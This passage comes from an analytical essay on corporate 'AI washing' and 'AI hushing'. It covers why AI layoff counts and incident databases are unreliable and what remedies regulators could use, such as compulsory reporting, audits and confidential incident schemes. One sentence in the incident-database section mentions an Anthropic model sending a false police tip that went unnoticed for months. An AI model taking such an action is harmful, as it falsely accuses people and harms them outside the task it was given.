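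In the same survey, 9% said that AI had fully replaced some roles, 45% that it had partly reduced the need for new hires, and 45% that it had made little or no difference to staffing. If the same managers answered both questions, anywhere from 5% to 45% could have emphasised AI when it had hardly affected their staffing. The survey therefore suggests that companies like to mention AI, but it doesn't show that 59% of them invented an excuse.

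Other evidence suggests that companies overstate AI's effect on jobs. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents whose organisations used AI expected it to reduce their workforce over the following year. A year later, only 14% said it had contributed to a reduction. But companies underestimated their use of AI, which in the latest official data was 2.3 percentage points higher than they had forecast six months earlier.

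Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, reports that among more than 21,000 US firms, employment grew by 10% at those that adopted AI. This finding is a useful check because it does not rely on companies' explanations. But a growing company may have more money to spend on AI, and a company that gains customers by using AI may cause job losses at rivals that don't use it.

Companies may also understate AI's role. In a survey by Resume Genius, another résumé company, 53% of 1,000 laid-off US workers believed that AI or automation had contributed to their layoff, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026). Workers seldom see how their employer chose whom to dismiss, so their suspicions are weak evidence. A more serious gap in what companies report is the jobs they never advertise. By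 June 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month overall, more than twice the average number of layoffs attributed to it.

Both cases could be right, because they concern different numbers. Companies may exaggerate how many of their announced layoffs AI caused, and the count of those layoffs may still leave out most of the jobs that AI has eliminated. The meaning of "caused by AI" is also debatable. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm has said that, whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" being replaced. If a company dismisses 100 people to pay for data centres, AI is the reason for the layoffs even though no software does those people's work.

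To avoid relying on companies' explanations, Goldman Sachs compares industries. It finds that industries using more AI tend to have weaker payroll growth, at least outside manufacturing. This is better evidence than a tally of announcements, but misreported AI use can still distort it. Suppose true AI use is 50% in one industry and 10% in another, and payrolls grow two percentage points more slowly in the first. Each extra point of AI use then goes with 0.05 points less growth. If the industries report 45% and 25% instead, an economist using those figures would get 0.1 points and think the relationship was twice as strong as it is.

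### Why incident counts are not rates

Some databases of AI incidents rely on press reports, so they can include cases that a company never reported to a regulator. They show that a certain kind of failure is possible, but they are most likely to capture dramatic events, well-known companies and victims who know that AI was involved. A driverless car that hits someone will probably make the news, but a model that wrongly rejects thousands of loan applications may not. The false police tip sent by one of Anthropic's models went unnoticed for months, so no journalist could have reported it at the time.

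A growing count does not have to mean that AI is becoming more dangerous. In this invented example, AI becomes safer while the number of incidents in the database doubles:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Times people used the AI | 10 million | 20 million |
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share that journalists report | 2% | 5% |
| Incidents in the database | 20 | 40 |
| Actual incidents per million uses | 100 | 40 |

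Researchers would need the number of AI incidents and the amount of AI use to calculate an incident rate. The share of companies using AI is a poor substitute for the amount of use, since a few companies account for most spending. Even with a good measure of use, the incident count could be incomplete, because incidents can be lost at any step between the event and the public record.

Researchers could try to estimate the number of missing incidents by comparing two databases. If one lists 100 incidents, another lists 80, and 40 appear in both, the first contains half of those in the second. If it also contains half of all incidents, the true total is about 200. But this works only if an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. If both databases rely on the same newspapers, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

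Journalists who rely on a company that has overstated or hidden its use of AI can also report the wrong cause for an incident. An analyst who reads only their reports may be unable to correct the mistake.

### Which sources can companies bend?

The table ranks the main sources from the hardest to the easiest for a company to distort. The order is a judgement based on how much control a company has over the data and what it gains by distorting them.

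| Source | How a company could distort it | What it can still help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll and unemployment statistics | Hardly at all, because they do not depend on why a company says it cut jobs | Is employment growing more slowly in industries that use more AI? |
| Payment data | By buying AI that it does not use, or paying for AI elsewhere | Is paid use growing, and is it spreading beyond a few heavy users? |
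| Surveys of workers | By hiding AI from employees, or discouraging them from admitting that they use it | How many people knowingly use AI at work? |
| Official business surveys | By answering falsely, although it gains little from changing a national total | What share of businesses use AI, and in which industries? |
| Press-based incident databases | By staying silent or giving another cause for the failure | What kinds of failure have already happened? |
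| Consultancy surveys | By exaggerating, with little chance that anyone will check | What do managers expect from AI, and what problems do they report? |
| New York's layoff notices | By leaving the automation box blank | Where and when do companies plan mass layoffs? |
| Annual reports, earnings calls and layoff announcements | By choosing what to mention and which reason to stress | What do companies want investors to believe about their AI? |

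Sources that are hard to distort can still lack the information policymakers need. Payroll statistics can show that an industry has fewer jobs than expected, but not whether AI, high interest rates or weak demand is responsible. Payment data cannot show whether a bank uses AI to summarise meetings or to refuse loans, which matters far more to a regulator than whether it pays for AI. Registers of high-risk systems could help show this, but they miss systems that providers decide not to register.

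Other gaps remain even if every company is honest. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) finds that official surveys of information technology, unlike surveys of workers, can show whether companies build or buy their AI. A government worried about dependence on a few AI suppliers would therefore learn more from the official surveys. Patents are better for identifying who is inventing new uses of AI.

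Policymakers can sometimes use sources with opposite biases to estimate a range for the true figure. If companies overstate AI's role in layoffs to investors and understate it to the state, the true share should lie between the two figures. For now, that range would run from none of New York's layoff notices to 21% of announced cuts nationwide, which is too wide to show how much retraining a government should pay for.

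## What would make companies report their use of AI accurately?

If regulators punish only companies that overstate their use of AI, other companies are safest saying less about it. Tougher enforcement could then replace AI washing with AI hushing and leave readers no better informed. No published study appears to have tested whether the SEC's 2024 cases had this effect. The closest evidence, from company statements about the environment and workforce diversity, suggests that legal pressure can make companies say less and use vaguer terms. Requiring companies to report specific facts about their use of AI looks like the most promising remedy, because vague claims wouldn't meet the requirement.

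### Did the 2024 cases silence anyone?

Large US companies as a group kept talking about AI. In Karasan's data, statements about AI in use more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, and their share of all AI passages stayed between 12% and 14%. But Karasan did not test the effect of enforcement, so the number might have risen faster without the SEC's cases. Some companies may also have gone quiet even though the total for the group rose.

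The cases were also a weak warning, because the settlements were small and most of the companies that the SEC accused in 2024 were private. A large listed company had little reason to think it would be next. Some companies responded by writing more in their filings. Intelligize's *SEC's AI Stance Holds Steady Under New Leadership* reports that the lending platform Upstart mentioned the SEC's AI-washing cases in its annual report.

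### What happened to green claims

The best-designed test examines what companies say after a lawsuit against a competitor. *Litigation Risk and Environmental Disclosure Decisions* (Robinson, Skinner and Wang, 2023) identifies seven lawsuits over environmental statements and examines earnings calls for two years before and after each. It compares companies in the same narrow industry as the defendant with companies in related industries, using 23,054 quarterly observations.

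After a lawsuit, the defendant's competitors talked more about the future and less about the past. On average, 25.5% of the words companies wrote about the environment were in sentences about the future, and a lawsuit raised that share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13.3%. Competitors' estimated emissions did not change. The shift is probably because nobody can yet check a target for 2050 the way they can check last year's emissions. The published version, *Does Litigation Risk Shape Environmental Disclosure Decisions?* (2025), reports mixed evidence on whether companies said less overall.

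A bank that reacted similarly might replace "our model handled 40% of customer calls last year" with "AI will transform customer service by 2030". Karasan's data show no such shift so far. Plans made up about 7% of AI passages before 2023 and 6% afterwards. However, Karasan studied filings, and managers have more freedom on earnings calls. Seven lawsuits are also weak evidence for predictions about AI. Three of them involved Exxon, although the result held when the researchers kept only the first of those.

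Companies may also say less when a regulator is examining their conduct. Maryland Smith Research's *Study Shows EPA's Unintended Effect on Voluntary Climate Disclosures by Public Firms* (2025) describes Mark Zakota's study of more than 60,000 earnings calls by 2,811 US-listed companies. Inspections or enforcement by the Environmental Protection Agency reduced the quantity and quality of companies' voluntary environmental disclosures by an average of 18%. Because the agency polices pollution rather than advertising, the closest AI parallel is an insurer that stops discussing its claims model while a regulator checks it for bias. The study is weaker evidence of how companies respond when regulators punish exaggerated claims.

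Canada's rules on environmental claims are more relevant to that question. In June 2024 Canada began requiring companies to support environmental claims about their business using an "internationally recognized methodology", which the law did not define. Ivey Business School's *Canada's anti-greenwashing rules are good business* (2024) reports that the Pathways Alliance, a fossil-fuel lobby group, shut down its website and social media feeds. Many companies heavily amended or withdrew their claims, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Bill C-15 proposes amendments to Competition Act*. The threat of a case was enough to prompt these changes. The law firm Osler found that nobody had challenged an environmental claim before the Competition Tribunal under the rules on deceptive marketing.

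The Canadian government conceded in its 2025 budget that the rules had in some cases "slowed or reversed efforts to protect the environment", according to Mondaq's *From confusion to clarity*. Canada has since dropped the methodology requirement but still requires adequate evidence. Customers were not necessarily worse off when companies withdrew their claims, because some of the claims may have been false and nobody has measured how many were true. But the undefined standard probably frightened some honest companies into silence, and "AI" is just as hard to define.

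Other evidence on greenhushing, the environmental equivalent of AI hushing, is harder to interpret. Grist describes a survey of 12 countries in which greenhushing was most common in France, at 82% of companies. France has laws that explicitly limit greenwashing, but countries differ in many other ways. Kondratjeva and Vitins (2024), in a student paper, found that greenwashing companies told investors less after the arrival of the EU's Green Claims Directive, but found no such link for what companies told consumers. Bloomberg Law's *'Greenhushing' Emerges as Anti-ESG Pressures Mount for Companies* (2025) attributes part of the trend to the Trump administration's attacks on companies with environmental and social goals.

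The companies with the most to report may hold back. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026), a study of 1,512 companies from 2003 to 2022, found that companies reported more as they did more about sustainability, but that the most active companies reported less. In the paper's model, publicity attracts scrutiny, which can hurt even a well-run company.

Suppose that 80% of well-run companies and 40% of badly run ones would pass such scrutiny. If the public sees a 35% chance that a company is well run, passing raises that to 52% and failing lowers it to 15%, so a well-run company gains 9.5 percentage points on average. If the public starts at 90%, passing raises that to 95% and failing lowers it to 75%, so a well-run company gains less than one point on average. An admired company therefore has little reason to invite scrutiny. If the same applies to AI, the companies that use it best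 may stop talking about it, which would make those that exaggerate more prominent. The study did not test the effect of enforcement.

### What happened to claims about diversity

Large US employers must give the government a confidential annual report on the sex and race of their staff at each job level. In 2023, after a long court case, the government released the reports of more than 19,000 federal contractors. Bourveau, Flam and Le (2026) used these reports in *Behind the Curtain of Workforce Diversity* to see what companies had known but kept private.

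Of 830 listed companies in the release, only 6.4% had already published their reports. Companies with a share of minority managers ten percentage points higher were about two percentage points more likely to have published, a third of the average rate. The share of women among managers made no difference.

None of these companies could claim ignorance, as a New York employer might about its hiring software. But the government released reports only from companies that had not objected, so most of the 830 had declined to publish their reports and then let the government do so. Many of them may have stayed silent out of habit rather than to protect a secret. The companies that did object may have had more to hide. According to London Business School's *Why companies do not always reveal employee data*, voluntary publication by large companies rose sharply after the release.

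*Diversity Washing* (Baker, Larcker and colleagues, 2024) compared how often listed US companies discussed diversity in SEC filings with how diverse their workforces were. Workforce diversity explained less than 1% of the variation in how often companies discussed it. Companies that discussed diversity a lot relative to how diverse they were were more likely to incur penalties for discrimination, but they also earned better ratings and attracted more money from funds with social goals. Their language was vaguer, which may have protected them, since courts had dismissed nearly all lawsuits over broken diversity commitments as puffery.

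The two studies are evidence that a compulsory, standard record can expose both washing and hushing, though neither tests whether punishing exaggeration causes silence. No such record exists for AI, and it would be harder to create, because employers know how to count their managers but don't agree on what counts as an AI system.

### Separate current use, pilots and plans

A regulator could set one definition of AI for all large companies and require each to report its systems in three categories. A hypothetical retailer might answer as follows.

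| Status | What the retailer reports |
|---|---|
| In use | A machine-learning model sets prices in 400 of 500 shops. Staff approve changes above 10%. |
| Pilot | Two shops have been testing a chatbot for staff questions since March. |
| Plan | The company intends to automate stock orders by 2028 but has not approved a budget. |

The retailer could no longer pass off its plan as a working product. Hushing would also be riskier, because leaving the pricing model off a compulsory list would be a false statement rather than a pure omission.

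Readers can't reliably sort companies' statements themselves. Even with explicit criteria, Karasan's language model missed almost half of the passages that described AI in use. Akyildirim (2026) concluded that compulsory environmental and social reporting helped outsiders uncover misrepresentation but did not prevent it. A similar rule for AI might therefore increase the number of known AI-washing cases, even if companies had become no less honest.

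Compulsory reporting can also produce boilerplate. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which companies' cybersecurity warnings were associated with later breaches, until SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to give such warnings regardless of their exposure. A question about how many shops use a model is harder to answer with boilerplate than a question about risk.

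The definition would need regular updating, and companies would argue about what it covers, as New York employers do. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee would avoid that problem by letting each company define AI for itself, but then readers could not compare the answers. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose adapting the SEC's cybersecurity rules instead, with guidance on which AI risks are material and a duty to report incidents. They found that about two-thirds of companies' AI disclosures stressed benefits without mentioning significant risks, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing*.

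### Compare what different audiences hear

Comparing a company's statements with other records can reveal exaggeration or concealment without anyone inspecting its AI. Allmendinger and colleagues matched AI incidents from public databases to the SEC filings of the companies involved. In half of the 1,901 incidents they could check, the company did not warn investors about that type of harm either before or after the incident.

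Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news media or democracy. Alphabet's filings did not cover one case in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

These gaps may be lawful, because the SEC requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors, and a Turkish newspaper's losses may never cost Alphabet anything. The share of incidents missed also depends on how closely a warning must match the incident. It would fall from 50% to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counted.

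Comparison gives lawyers a reason to make companies' statements blander. Pao and colleagues advise companies to check investor statements for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a testable claim. The environmental lawsuits suggest that companies switch to safer wording. But Pao and colleagues also tell companies to use terms consistently and to document the basis for each claim before making it, which should improve accuracy. Comparison works best when at least one record must contain specific facts, because a lawyer can soften a speech more easily than the number of shops on a compulsory form.

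### Bring in outside auditors

An auditor with access to a company's records could check figures that outsiders can't see, such as Nate's internal automation rate. Audits mainly correct AI washing, but they could also expose AI hushing if the auditor had to list every AI system the company uses.

Publishing the results can also lead companies to improve their AI. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which an independent audit exposed gaps in AI systems' error rates and the providers then narrowed them. That research doesn't show whether the companies also described their AI more accurately.

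The main objection to audits is that companies can withhold bad results when they choose and pay the auditor, as some New York employers did with their bias audits. A regulator could prevent this by appointing the auditor or receiving the report directly.

Auditing everyone would be expensive, but random checks might be enough. The hypothetical bookkeeping start-up described earlier gains from lying unless its chance of being caught exceeds 15%, and that chance is now 10%. If a regulator also audited one in ten such companies at random and always caught the lie, the chance would rise to 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%, and the start-up would no longer gain from lying.

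### Let companies report failures in confidence

AI incident reporting could be modeled on aviation's. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, though not for accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for AI would reduce hushing about failures, because a lender could report that its model had rejected the wrong applicants without giving those applicants grounds to sue.

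Aviation is an imperfect parallel because a pilot who reports a near miss could have died in a crash, while a lender does not share the harm when its model rejects someone unfairly. An AI scheme would probably need a duty to report as well as protection for those who do.

Companies would also need to trust that their reports would stay confidential. The release of the workforce reports, which employers had filed in confidence, gives them reason to doubt this. California's SB 53 addresses the problem by exempting incident reports from public-records requests.

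Publicity can itself make companies safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found fewer injuries at US mines after the law required their operators to include safety records in reports to investors. A fully confidential scheme would not put that pressure on companies.

### Protect and reward insiders

Employees can expose both washing and hushing, since they see how the work gets done. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects, but only in cases with penalties and repayments above $1 million. None of its settlements with Delphia, Global Predictions, Rimar or Presto reached that amount, so a reward for exposing them would have been unlikely. The programme also covers only securities law, so a recruiter who knows that a model rejects applications no person has read usually couldn't claim a reward.

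A lower threshold would help with small AI cases, although it would bring the SEC more weak tips. Rewards can also tempt employees to go to a regulator before the company has a chance to fix the problem. Rewards achieve little when few people know the truth, as at Nate, where the founder allegedly restricted access to the automation rate.

Pao and colleagues report that large frontier developers in Connecticut must give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymised internal reports of catastrophic risk. This will make it harder for executives to claim they didn't know about those risks. But the law does not cover ordinary exaggeration about AI, or companies that use AI without developing it and hide that use.

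### Punish denial as well as boasting

In 2024 the law firm Morrison Foerster suggested in *SEC Targets "AI Washing" With Two New Settled Cases* that the SEC's "next frontier" might be companies that fail to mention their reliance on AI. None of the cases described here was brought for that reason. Ju found that competition mostly pushes companies towards washing, but notes that hushing also misdirects investment, yet gets little attention from the SEC.

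Deterring both companies equally requires different fines. The start-up gains $6 million by overstating its AI and has a 10% chance of discovery, so to be deterred it must expect to lose at least $60 million if caught. The invented recruitment agency gains $1.4 million a year by denying that it uses AI and has a 5% chance of discovery, so $28 million would be enough. These sums are many times what either company gains, which is a reason to improve detection before raising fines.

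Penalties for both overstating and understating AI use could leave an honest company feeling trapped. Kushal Bhimjiani, a general counsel, told Bloomberg Law that companies were "sued for saying too much, sued for saying too little" about environmental and social goals. Regulators could reduce that risk by punishing false denials and false answers on compulsory forms, but not ordinary silence. They could also give companies time to correct honest mistakes, as Colorado's law does. Without a clear definition of AI, however, heavier penalties would probably make companies' statements vaguer, as they seem to have done in Canada.

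### Where the remedies conflict

A record that helps an auditor can also help someone suing the company. Suppose an insurer's engineer writes that its model wrongly refuses 4% of claims. The directors need to know this, but customers whose claims were refused could use it to sue. Pao and colleagues warn that shareholders could use Connecticut's internal reports to argue that a company knew its public statements were false. A cautious company might therefore discourage employees from writing down problems like these, leaving auditors and whistleblowers with less evidence.

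Confidentiality makes it safer for companies to be candid but keeps the public uninformed. Suppose the insurer has 100 incidents a year and would report 20 of them publicly or 80 in confidence. Under a confidential scheme, the regulator would learn of 80 incidents instead of 20, but customers would learn of none. This trade-off is worthwhile if the regulator investigates the reports. If it is as passive as New York City's agency was about hiring software, the extra reports may go unread, and customers will have lost the only information they could act on.

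One compromise is to publish incidents that harmed someone and keep near misses confidential, much as aviation excludes accidents from its protection. The insurer would have to notify customers whose claims its model had wrongly refused, and they could still sue using their own evidence. It could confidentially report an error that an employee caught in time. This would give the insurer a reason to describe harmful errors as near misses, so an outside auditor would need to check a sample of the confidential reports.
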